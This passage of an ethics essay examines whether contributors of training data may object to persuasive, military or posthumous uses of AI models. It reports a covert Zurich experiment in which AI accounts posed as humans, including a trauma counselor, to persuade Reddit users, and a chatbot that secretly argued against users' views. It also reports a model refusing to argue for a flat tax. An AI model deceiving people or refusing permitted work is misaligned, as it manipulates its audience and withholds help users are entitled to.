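Suppose an essayist called Ines has argued for thirty years that her country should admit more refugees. A party that wants to close the border now uses a general-purpose model, trained partly on her essays, to write its leaflets. The leaflets contain none of her sentences and do not mention her.

Her position does resemble the composers' in one way. They could object to the film without having lost money or reputation, because their work was helping to move an audience toward a conclusion they were said to reject. Ines can object on the same grounds if her essays made the model even slightly better at writing about refugees.

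But the leaflet does not distort her essays, because readers do not see any of her work in altered form. Nobody who reads the leaflet will think worse of her. She might reply that the model itself is a mangled version of everything it learned from. That would be equally true when it writes a leaflet for her own side, so it is no reason to object to the party's leaflet in particular.

The studio also chose its composers. Platte explains that the film's music director, Alfred Newman, wanted Soviet music partly to make a story about Soviet spies seem authentic. Newman could have written a score himself, as he often did. The party, however, did not choose Ines, and neither it nor the developer can remove her writing from the model for this one job.

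The analogy becomes much closer if the party does choose her. It might ask a model for a leaflet that quotes her estimate of how many refugees need homes and presents her as an expert who admits the country is full. That would misrepresent a recognizable work under its author's name, as the cropped collages did. The model should either refuse to write the leaflet or make her actual position clear. It should still help the party quote her accurately and argue that she is wrong.

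### The arguments on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. Anyone whose mind changes awards the successful commenter a "delta". These deltas show which arguments worked, so the forum's large collection of arguments is very useful for research on persuasion.

OpenAI used the forum to test its models, including o1 and o3-mini. It had them reply to posts and asked human raters to compare their replies with ones that users had written. In early 2025 it reported that its models' replies were more persuasive than a human's about 80 to 90% of the time. OpenAI ran the test to find out whether its models were becoming dangerously persuasive, so even a user who hates automated propaganda might be glad to have contributed.

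Researchers at the University of Zurich went further by having AI models post more than 1,700 comments on the forum without telling its users, over about four months ending in March 2025. Some models received only the post they were answering. Others also received a guess at the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's Reddit history. A third version had been trained on comments that had won deltas. Some accounts used false identities, such as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data.

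The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university that the researchers had deceived users, experimented on them without permission and broken the forum's rule that people must disclose AI-written comments. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first it said that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a paper on the tactics the AI accounts used, still lists the original draft's authors as anonymous.

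Most of these objections came from users as the audience. The people whose winning comments trained the third version also had a complaint as contributors, and it is better than Ines's. They wrote for a forum with a stated purpose and published rules, on the understanding that people there argue openly. Using their comments to train a disguised machine broke that understanding. Their complaint does not depend on which side the machine argued. The accounts argued against whatever the poster believed, and a disguised account arguing for a commenter's own cause would have broken the same rules.

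### How persuasive are the models?

Ines has more reason to worry if models are very good at changing minds. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. So a chatbot that argues for closing the border probably threatens her cause more than a leaflet does.

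Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters who helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. The models also raised more money for a charity than professional canvassers did.

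The advantage seems to come from how many factual claims models make. Models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to supply information made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, while personal details about the listener added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that AI became much worse at reducing belief in conspiracy theories when it had to argue without evidence.

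These findings weaken the case for a contributor's veto. If models persuade by producing many facts quickly, they don't depend much on how well any one contributor argued. The Zurich researchers' draft reported that the model trained on winning comments earned deltas about half as often as the other two versions, though still more often than human commenters. In the 2025 experiments, training models on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier AI conversations produced no significant gain. The models may still have learned something from good arguers during pretraining, but both results suggest that they don't persuade mainly by copying successful arguments.

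Large effects in paid studies may not carry over to politics. The 2026 study found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers followed up five to ten months later. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted support by about 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points, but people outside a study can decline to have one.

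In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not shown up in the real world. Campaigns are only beginning to try AI persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. A one-point shift among enough voters could decide a close election, but the evidence does not suggest that voters are helpless against a chatbot.

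### Arguments belong to everyone

Defenders of free expression have a strong reply to Ines. Arguments are public goods, since one person's use of an argument leaves no less of it for others. Like the poet, Ines let strangers use her work as they judged right when she published her figures on refugees. If she could stop her opponents from using her facts, they could stop her from using theirs, and she would struggle to answer them.

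Almost every political position has opponents among the millions of people whose writing trained a model. If each had a veto, the model could not argue for anything controversial. That would at least be even-handed, but it would deny help to a small charity that cannot afford a speechwriter as well as to a rich party that can. If the developer honored only some objections, the best-organized side would gain an advantage unrelated to the quality of its arguments.

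Such a rule would also give developers more power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in the 2026 study that the companies behind persuasive models could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A developer could do that and say it was only respecting its contributors. Refusals can also be uneven without anyone intending it. In test runs to prepare the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the model GPT-5.6-terra refused five times out of ten to argue for a flat tax that would cost poorer people more. In one refusal it offered to compare tax systems instead.

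Free expression does not oblige a developer to help every campaign. A printer may turn down a pamphlet, and a party can still write its own material without a model's help. The reply defeats Ines's claim to reserve her arguments, but the developer may still keep its model out of campaigning for its own reasons. John Stuart Mill, who defended open debate, also thought that people should hear arguments from those who sincerely believe them. A campaign's chatbot falls short of that ideal, which is a reason to tell voters that they are talking to a chatbot.

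### A rule for the audience

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A rule against covert or targeted manipulation would forbid a model to pose as a human voter, invent evidence, or secretly use what it has inferred about someone's fears. Many developers already have such rules, and the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, whatever data trained the system.

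A rule against deceptive persuasion rests on a duty to the audience. A model trained only on the work of enthusiastic volunteers could deceive voters just as effectively, and the voters would have the same complaint. The rule would have prohibited an AI from posing as a trauma counselor on r/ChangeMyView, and nobody would have needed to find out whose comments had trained it. By contrast, a rule against advocacy that contributors dislike requires the developer to learn what contributors think and decide whose objections count. It would also keep honest arguments from people who might want to hear them.

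An audience rule still has to specify what models must disclose. The evidence on whether disclosure weakens persuasion is mixed. *Just the Facts* found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, while *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. The two results may not conflict, because the second study's disclosures included a card showing the chatbot's actual instructions, and its subject was ordinary policy instead of conspiracy theories. People are entitled to know that a campaign is trying to persuade them even if knowing doesn't change their answer. Kalla's small result for hidden persuasion weakens the argument from harm but does not make the deception acceptable.

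Targeting is harder to regulate. A good canvasser talks to parents about school places and to retired people about pensions, and a model that does the same openly has not manipulated anyone. Personal details added little persuasion in the 2025 experiments, so the case against targeting depends mainly on secrecy, privacy and the exploitation of vulnerable people.

Requiring models to be accurate might protect audiences more than either of these. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it, but became much worse at strengthening it when told to give only accurate information. Such a requirement handicaps whichever side relies on falsehoods, without anyone having to choose a side. But it cannot stop a campaign from misleading people with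 carefully selected facts, as human campaigns often do.

These rules would give the members of r/ChangeMyView most of what they asked for. Ines would get less because, although the party could not misquote her or deceive her neighbors, it could use the model to write an honest leaflet for a policy she hates.

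## May contributors refuse to have their data serve military work?

Floris De Hingh, a Dutch Pokémon Go player, used to film streets and buildings with his phone for in-game rewards, and once scanned the inside of his apartment. In June 2026 the newspaper *Trouw* reported that such scans had helped train a navigation system for military drones and robots. *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped develop technology* (2026), NL Times' English summary of the report, quotes De Hingh, who called this "tragic" and said he was very opposed to the American war against Iran.

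De Hingh is a real counterpart to the pacifist poet, though he objected to a particular war rather than all wars. Unlike the poet and the essayist Ines, he can name the product, its maker and the customer.

### Where the scans went

Niantic, the game's developer, asked players who opted into scanning for separate permission to keep the footage. The terms gave it a license it could pass on to other companies. The license was also perpetual, according to the wording quoted in PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones*. When Niantic described its plans for the data in 2024, the uses that 404 Media quoted were smart glasses, robotics, content creation and "autonomous systems". A careful reader of that list might have expected the data to be used for delivery robots, but probably not for military work.

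The scans helped train a *visual positioning system*. GPS finds a position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. A visual system instead compares a camera's view with a 3D model of the world. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, explains that two recognizable points a few pixels wide can be enough to determine a location.

Niantic sold its games in 2025 and moved the mapping technology into a new company, Niantic Spatial. That December, the new company announced a partnership with Vantor, a defense contractor that supplies imagery to American intelligence. According to the announcement (Vantor, 2025), Vantor's software locates a drone by matching its camera feed to Vantor's terrain data, while Niantic Spatial's model locates people and vehicles on the ground. The drone and the people below can then share coordinates without GPS. If the system works as announced, the players helped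 more with finding a soldier's position than with steering the drone. That is a smaller role than some headlines suggested, but someone who objects to the war the soldier is fighting would find little comfort in it.

Niantic Spatial and Vantor told the Guardian's Josh Taylor that their partnership was at an early stage and that Vantor had not received the scans. They confirmed that the scans had been used to train Niantic's models, and Niantic Spatial stressed that players had opted in. Vantor had already told *Trouw* that it would not use the game's data, but it declined to say whether the model it planned to deploy had been trained on that data. Android Authority's *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their targets?* (2026) cautions that nothing directly links Vantor's system to the players' scans. De Hingh's contribution to any military product is therefore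 likely but unproven.

### "Not a copy"

In its fullest reply, Niantic Spatial told Kotaku that its models are "the product of that training, not a copy of" the scans, and give nobody access to them. This is a good answer to a complaint about privacy. If De Hingh worries that a stranger will look around his living room, it matters a great deal whether Vantor has the footage.

Withholding a contributor's footage from an army doesn't answer his objection to the war, because the army has no use for the footage itself. It wants the ability to find a position from a picture, which the model has. Suppose a hospital promised never to give its patients' records to insurers, then used the records to train a model that sets insurance premiums and sold insurers the model. The patients would rightly think the hospital had broken its promise. An objection to a use of data can therefore apply to a model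 trained on that data.

Niantic Spatial doesn't owe the players control over everything it builds afterwards, though, even if its engineers learned from the early model how to build a better one with other images. The company told *Trouw* that the scans had trained an "early version" of its model, which leaves open how much the players contributed to the present one. If the present model started from the early version's weights, the scans still shape it directly. If the company started again with new images and used the early version to sort or label them, the players' influence is weaker. If it started again without using the early version at all, it could honestly tell the players that they have no part in the new model.

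Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology in Delft, told *Trouw* that the original data in such models can no longer be traced. DroneXL concludes that this makes Vantor's denial impossible to disprove. That may be true for an outsider inspecting the model, but a developer can keep records of its training data and starting model, so the companies could answer the question without tracing any particular scan.

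The players have one advantage over the poet in that, as a group, they may have been hard to replace. Brian McClendon, Niantic Spatial's technology chief, told Fortune that the company treats the players' scans as very high-quality training data that help its models interpret poorer images. Van den Hoven thinks the system would never have developed so quickly without them. Still, no one would have noticed if De Hingh alone had withheld all his scans.

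Whether contributors have a claim depends mostly on what they thought they were agreeing to when they filmed. They accepted a broad license, but it worked much like a biobank's blanket consent, in a setting where people expect their scans to improve a game. Van den Hoven said they had "clearly been fooled". They could have decided for themselves if the company had warned them that it might sell the resulting technology to defense contractors.

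Niantic Spatial sells a specialized product and deals with its customers one at a time, so it could ask players before including their scans in a model for defense work, or train that model without those scans. Vantor could still buy a positioning system, though perhaps a worse one. The poet's developer has no comparable option because it serves everyone with one model.

### The mathematician and the image labelers

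In January 1947 *The Atlantic* published a letter by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during World War II. A researcher at an aircraft company developing guided missiles had asked him for a copy of a wartime paper, and Wiener refused. He wrote that after Hiroshima, giving out scientific information was not necessarily an innocent act. He conceded that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so refusing to share past work was only a formal protest. He said he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

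Wiener thus claimed the right to withhold what he had not yet given the company. He didn't claim that it had to stop building missiles because his mathematics had already helped it.

Other contributors to military work never had Wiener's chance to refuse. In 2019 The Intercept reported that Google had used online workers to label images for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The workers, hired through a company called Figure Eight, did not know what their labels were for. Katie, the data labeler who balked at photographs of border crossings, could at least guess the purpose from the pictures, but someone marking cars and buildings can't.

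These workers had a strong claim to be told what their work was for. Whoever assigned the task knew its purpose, and one sentence in the job description would have let each worker accept or decline. They had this claim whether or not Project Maven was wrong, and Google could still have hired willing workers.

### Who sets the limits now?

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including "warfighting," automated decisions, logistics and intelligence.

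Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused in February, and in March Hegseth designated its products a risk to the military's supply chain.

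Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found one such designation unlawful and wrote that invoking national security is no "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case.

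OpenAI accepted military use of its models for "all lawful purposes" but says it rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract text in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is narrower, forbidding the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also relies on running the models on remote servers rather than on weapons, controlling its own safety filters, and keeping security-cleared staff involved.

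Google's terms are looser. Under them, its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts Nolan consulted for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) think this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock, thinks the contract requires Google to remove safeguards that block a lawful use. By May 1, the Pentagon had named eight companies in agreements about AI on its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

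Company executives and defense officials negotiated all of these limits. There is no sign that anyone consulted the people whose words and pictures trained the models, or that any contributor's objection changed a clause.

Employees have had some influence, though less than they used to. In 2018 a petition signed by thousands and several resignations led Google to give up Project Maven. In 2026 close to 600 employees, and later about a thousand, signed a letter against Google's classified deal with the Pentagon, but the company went ahead. Alex Turner, a researcher at its AI laboratory DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. The section headings in Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* include a lunch with the company's chief scientist, a message to its chief executive and a proposed framework that went unevaluated. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*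 (Biddle, 2026) describes another employee, Sofia Liguori, who had joined to work on routing electricity more efficiently and resigned in October over the company's American and Israeli military contracts. Google did leave a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

Protesting users probably achieved something too. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon led to boycotts of ChatGPT, staff dissent and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. On March 2, days after announcing the deal, OpenAI added a clause against deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI says the clause clarifies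 principles that it and the Pentagon already shared, but the timing suggests that the protests helped.

Many of those users were also contributors, since OpenAI may train on their chats. But they had influence because they could cancel their paid subscriptions, and the poet doesn't have one. The new clause also covers only "U.S. persons and nationals", so De Hingh, in the Netherlands, gained nothing from it.

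### What makes war different

Killing is the gravest thing people use AI for, and nobody can reverse it if a model helps select the wrong house for a missile. By contrast, a contributor whose essays help a political party she dislikes can campaign for the other side next year. So a developer that weighs contributors' objections should give more weight to an objection to killing than to one about advertising.

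But refusing to help can also lead to deaths. Ukraine's drones must navigate while Russia jams GPS, and DroneXL reports that the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point went through seven generations of navigation systems in about three years to achieve this. Van den Hoven, who thought the players had been fooled, also said it would be a good development if visual positioning helped Ukraine win a just war. Some Ukrainian players may be glad to have scanned a statue for that purpose. Because war is so grave, every decision about helping an army calls for care, including a decision to refuse.

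Many contributors also live in countries that an army using the model may attack. Suppose an engineer in Iran spent years answering questions on a Persian-language forum. A model learned some of its Persian from her answers, and an American officer now uses it to read intercepted messages and choose targets in her city. Her objection is partly moral and partly a matter of self-preservation, because the strikes may kill her. Using a person's own words to help kill her also seems especially ugly.

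Still, her neighbor, who never posted anything, has just as strong a claim not to die in an unjust attack. Such an attack is wrong because of what it does to the people in the city, regardless of whose writing taught the model Persian. If the attack is justified, the engineer's forum posts don't make it wrong. Ukraine, for example, doesn't have to stop translating Russian radio traffic even if some of the soldiers it overhears once edited Wikipedia.

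Her position matters more in deciding what the model may do, because she bears some of the most serious risks of that decision and has no vote in the country that makes it. An American who objects can write to a senator. Developers who protect only Americans leave out people like her, who have the fewest other ways to be heard.

Defenders of military contracts reply that these decisions belong to elected governments. OpenAI justifies its agreement partly by its belief in democracy, and says it wants those defending the United States to have the best tools. The argument has considerable merit, because legislatures answer to voters and company executives do not, and a self-selected group of contributors might know little about the threats a country faces. But an elected government's authority to fight a war doesn't oblige every supplier to help on whatever terms the government wants. Even Lin's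 ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, a Pentagon official said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from the company's technology. One developer's limit may therefore affect which companies supply an army more than it affects the army's actions.

### Pacifists and their taxes

In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled against an Amish employer who had refused on religious grounds to pay social security taxes. The court reasoned that if a pacifist could withhold the share of his taxes that pays for war, so could everyone with a religious objection to some item of spending, and the tax system could not function.

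Each taxpayer adds a tiny amount to a fund that pays for both hospitals and bombers, and contributors of training data seem to be in a similar position. If taxpayers have no veto over military spending, it is hard to see why contributors should have one over military uses of a model.

Since 1972, members of Congress have proposed bills that would put objectors' taxes into a fund for nonmilitary spending, but none has passed. Even if one did, Congress could give the army the same budget from other people's taxes. Objectors would have the comfort of not having paid for it. A poet who objects to military work would get about the same comfort if a developer removed her poems from its training data.

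The comparison fails in other ways too. Taxpayers can usually vote, so even those who lose the argument over the defense budget have had a part in it. De Hingh can't vote in the United States, and neither he nor an American contributor has a vote at Niantic Spatial. Taxpayers can also look up what their government spends on its army, but The Intercept had to sue for the AI contracts, and many of the pages it received were heavily redacted.

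However, lacking a vote doesn't give foreign contributors a veto. Foreign residents pay taxes in countries where they can't vote, and few people think this entitles them to stop a government from buying tanks. The usual remedy for having no say is to be given one, so foreign contributors have a stronger claim to be heard, and developers may have a duty to find out what they think.

A state may also compel people to pay for a common defense because it has public authority over them and owes them protection in return. A company that crawls the web has no such authority. The tax analogy shows that a government may spend a pacifist's taxes on war, but it doesn't show that a company may train a model on the pacifist's data without asking, or that the company must sell that model to an army.

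### Targets, trucks and field hospitals

"Military work" covers very different tasks. Helping choose which building to bomb contributes directly to killing. Planning truck routes contributes less directly, and how much less depends on whether the trucks carry food or shells. A model that assists a surgeon at a field hospital helps save lives, and the Geneva Conventions require armies to care for wounded enemies as well as their own soldiers.

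Pacifists have long disagreed about how much cooperation with the military is acceptable. During the Second World War, American draft law let objectors serve in the army without weapons, and many became medics. Others refused to serve in the army at all and did civilian work, such as fighting forest fires. Some went to prison instead of cooperating with the draft. If a developer asked contributors only whether they objected to military use, it would group those who would let their data support a military ambulance service with those who would not.

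The companies' limits don't follow these distinctions closely and concentrate on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too slow and large to run on a drone anyway. A ban on autonomous weapons still allows a model to suggest targets to an officer who approves each one. That use is much closer to what the poet objects to, since she thinks bombing people is wrong whether or not an officer makes the final decision.

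Model refusals are an awkward way to draw these lines. Translating a Persian sentence about a family in a basement could help a medic find the wounded or help an officer plan a strike, and the model can't distinguish the two uses from the sentence alone. A contract can name the unit and its purpose, so a supplier could agree to serve a medical corps and not a targeting cell. But the supplier also has to be able to check how the model is used. The DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues feared uses of their work that they could not see or verify.

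A developer that wanted to give weight to contributors' objections could therefore set its strictest limits on choosing targets and leave medical help unrestricted. Many pacifists, perhaps including the poet, would accept that. The strictest pacifists would still object to the field hospital, because it sends soldiers back to the front.

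## Do the objections of the dead count?

The pacifist poet's poems will probably stay in training data after she dies. Some models learn almost entirely from authors who died long ago, and ordinary people also leave posts and photographs behind. Öhman and Floridi, in *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry*, cite an estimate that the number of dead Americans with a Facebook profile grows by about 1.7 million a year.

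A dead person can't complain to a newspaper, cancel a subscription or change her mind, and she will never find out what the model did. Philosophers disagree about whether she still has anything at stake. A *posthumous interest* is an interest someone had while alive that events after her death can still satisfy or defeat. If such interests exist, a developer that ignores her objection after her death may wrong her. If they don't, the developer may still have reason to respect her objection, but only for the sake of other people.

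### Can anything harm the dead?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977) that events can harm a person after death. He distinguishes the *fulfillment* of a want, which is the wanted thing happening, from its *satisfaction*, the pleasant feeling of believing it has happened. Either can occur without the other. A man may get the promotion he longed for and feel nothing, or die happy in the false belief that his son survived a war. Feinberg thinks people mostly care about fulfillment. A person's wants can still be fulfilled or thwarted after she dies, even though she can no longer feel satisfaction.

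Many of a person's interests end when she dies, such as her interest in enjoying a house or in writing an excellent book herself. Her interests in her reputation, her children's welfare or the success of a political cause can survive her. The poet's objection to war can survive too, but her wish to be paid for her poems mostly doesn't, unless she wanted the money for her children.

Feinberg argues that events after a person's death can harm that person, even though they will never know about them, because living people can also be harmed without knowing it. If hundreds of strangers in a distant town believe a vicious lie about someone, the lie damages that person's interest in a good reputation even if they never hear of it. Feinberg also imagines a man who spends thirty years building an institution. In one version, the institution collapses a month before the man dies, but his friends hide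 the news and he dies content. In another, it begins to fail a month after his death. Most people would agree that the collapse harmed the man in the first version, and Feinberg sees no relevant difference in the second.

The obvious difference is that the man in the first version still existed. The philosopher Ernest Partridge based his reply on this difference. "Nothing happens to the dead," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The interests of the dead*. An interest has to belong to somebody, and after a death there is nobody left to have it. According to *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood's (2025) survey of the debate, Joan Callahan rejected the idea of posthumous harm for the same reason.

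Partridge also accepted that, on his view, a lie doesn't harm a living man if it never affects his experience. That is hard to believe. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray and mock him behind his back but are always polite to his face. Most of us would say his life is going worse than he thinks.

### Who suffers the harm, and when?

Suppose a woman asks her family to cremate her, and they bury her instead. If the burial harms her when it happens, the harm has no victim, because she is already dead. If it harmed her while she was alive, the burial seems to affect the past.

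George Pitcher places the harm within the person's lifetime. As Hauskeller (2017) explains, Pitcher's 1984 article "The Misfortunes of the Dead" distinguishes the *post-mortem person*, who is dead, from the *ante-mortem person*, the person as she was when alive. Pitcher argues that only the ante-mortem person can be harmed, but that events after her death can harm her.

This doesn't require the future to cause anything in the past. Heathwood gives the example of Mia, who smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. If she smokes again five years later, that makes it true that today's cigarette was not her last, without changing the cigarette itself. In the same way, burying the woman settles whether her wish, when she held it, was one her family would carry out. On Pitcher's view, she was worse off all along, though nobody could have known it.

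Pitcher's answer handles the problem of timing well, but his account of harm looks too broad. He roughly defines harm as anything that goes against a person's important desires or interests, in a passage quoted in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers years later and Parfit never hears of it, it is odd to say that Parfit's life has gone better. Parfit suggested counting only a person's desires about their own life.

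Under that restriction, a bombing after the poet's death arguably doesn't harm her, because her wish that nobody bomb cities is about the world. But her wish that her own poems play no part in a bombing is about her life's work, so her contribution gives her a stake that a pacifist who never published anything lacks. The developer could fulfill this wish by leaving out her poems, without making the model refuse anyone.

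Another difficulty is that we usually ignore wishes people no longer have, and the dead no longer have any. Richard Brandt's six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but nobody thinks the family must arrange it if he has lost interest by then. Those who believe people can be harmed after death reply that some wishes, like the boy's, depend on the person still having them, while a wish to be cremated does not. Heathwood doubts that this is enough, because even if the boy had insisted at six that he must ride however he felt at fifty, skipping the ride would seem no loss to him.

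Heathwood also considers the possibility that posthumous harm is real but gives us no reason to act. A patient would rather learn that he had ten hours of agony yesterday, now forgotten, than that he faces one hour tomorrow. If past harms don't matter to decisions, perhaps we can ignore posthumous harms, which lie in the victim's past. It is unclear, though, whether other people should discount a person's past harms as that person does. The debate makes it reasonable to think that the dead have something at stake, but it doesn't settle how much weight a developer should give it.

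### Keeping faith for the sake of the living

Partridge thought we should not slander the dead or disregard their wills. One can defend these duties by pointing to how they benefit the living. Alfred Nobel left most of his fortune to fund prizes. If Swedes of his time had routinely ignored wills, he would have had little reason to write one, and there would be no Nobel Prizes. People can make plans that reach beyond their own deaths only if they expect their survivors to cooperate, and survivors have reason to cooperate because they have such plans too.

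If developers discarded every objection when the objector died, an opt-out would be worth much less to a writer of eighty than to one of thirty. This argument is strongest for promises and recorded wishes, because living people rely on them. It gives little reason to act on guesses about what somebody would have wanted.

It also allows limits, since the living have an interest in not being bound by their ancestors' wishes forever. English and American law has long stopped landowners from using their wills to control their land indefinitely. On Pitcher's view, by contrast, the time since a death makes no difference in itself. A man who died in 1822 was as much a person as one who died last year, and thwarting his wishes harms him just as much.

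### Corpses, chatbots and medical records

Some companies already sell chatbots that imitate the dead. Öhman and Floridi propose treating the data a person leaves behind as an *informational corpse*, part of the person rather than her property. They base this on the code of ethics of the International Council of Museums, which requires respect for the dignity of human remains even if no one notices an insult. A company following such a code could not use a dead person's data purely for profit.

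They propose three minimum rules. Firms should tell customers how their data may be displayed after they die. Firms should not let a bot's depiction of its user drift far from what the user signed up for, which could easily happen after a few years of upgrades. And people should upload only their own data, so that nobody could turn a dead relative into a bot.

These rules suit a chatbot that speaks as one particular woman, which is like a museum case that displays one particular skeleton. They offer little guidance for a general-purpose model trained on her blog and millions of others, because its users don't encounter her.

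Medical records are a closer comparison, because researchers combine large numbers of them. De Miguel Beriain et al. point out in *Data of Deceased People* that a patient's data stop being personal data under Europe's main privacy law when she dies. In *Enabling Posthumous Medical Data Donation*, Krutzinna, Taddeo and Floridi (2019) want people to be able to donate their records, but only by choice. Other writers have argued that researchers need no consent because everyone has a duty to help others when it requires little sacrifice. Krutzinna and colleagues reply that someone may die if an organ is withheld, whereas one missing record makes little difference to a population study.

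The draft code requires consent even where the law does not. Donors may exclude parts of their records and restrict how researchers use the rest, and they may change their minds until they die. The institution holding the data must note these restrictions in full and honor them. Anyone may record an objection to donating. The institution must not sell the data, and it may refuse a donation that would endanger the donor's relatives, for example by revealing an inherited disease.

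Their reasoning about the missing record applies equally to text. Leaving one dead author's work out of the next training corpus would barely affect the model's users, so a developer needs only a modest reason to do it. Making the model refuse every military request would affect its users far more, so a developer would need a stronger reason.

Krutzinna and colleagues also argue that it is wrong, without proper justification, to frustrate people's desire to do good after death. Suppose one of the last speakers of a language recorded hundreds of hours of stories so that strangers could learn it. If posthumous interests count, her interest in teaching the language is a reason *for* training a model on the recordings.

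### A wish on the register

Organ donation shows how institutions handle the wishes of the dead. In *Defining Data Donation After Death*, Shaw (2019) explains that consent can come from a register the donor signed or, if there is no record, from a relative. In countries with an opt-out system, the law can presume consent unless the person recorded an objection. Relatives often block a donation that the dead person had agreed to, although they have no legal right to do so and, Shaw reports, normally little ethical basis. He thinks relatives have a better case with genetic data, which may reveal their own risk of disease.

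Relatives are useful witnesses to what a person wanted. A son may know that his mother changed her mind a month before she died. But a careful doctor distinguishes what she wanted from what the son wants.

Donors can choose which organs to give but not who receives them, because choosing recipients would let them discriminate. A pacifist can refuse to donate her kidneys, for example, but she can't donate them and bar soldiers from receiving them. The draft code for medical data does let donors restrict how their data is used. The difference makes sense because patients die waiting for scarce organs, while researchers can usually manage without one more record.

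Shaw proposes that people record their wishes in a *data advance directive* and name a guardian to decide about uses they did not foresee. He also considers an expiry date, perhaps fifty years after death, but points out that by then the data might be embedded in thousands of analyses. The same problem arises much sooner when data is used to train a model.

### Three dead writers

Suppose the pacifist poet signed a statement a year before she died, asking that nobody use her poems to train models that serve armies. The evidence of her wishes could hardly be better. The developer should leave the poems out of its next model, because it can't exclude them only from the model's military uses.

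A strong enough reason can override even a clear wish. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published them, including *The Trial*, and few readers regret that he did. By Brod's account, he had told Kafka that he would refuse, so Kafka could have asked someone else. A developer has no comparable excuse for ignoring the poet's wish, since it would lose little without the poet's 60,000 tokens.

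Now suppose an enemy invades her country five years after her death, and her daughter says the poet would have supported its defense. The daughter could be right. Bertrand Russell went to prison in 1918 for his pacifist writing and later supported the war against Hitler. But others remained pacifists throughout that war, and the daughter can only guess which the poet would have done. The poet's written wish should stand unless she authorized someone to revise it.

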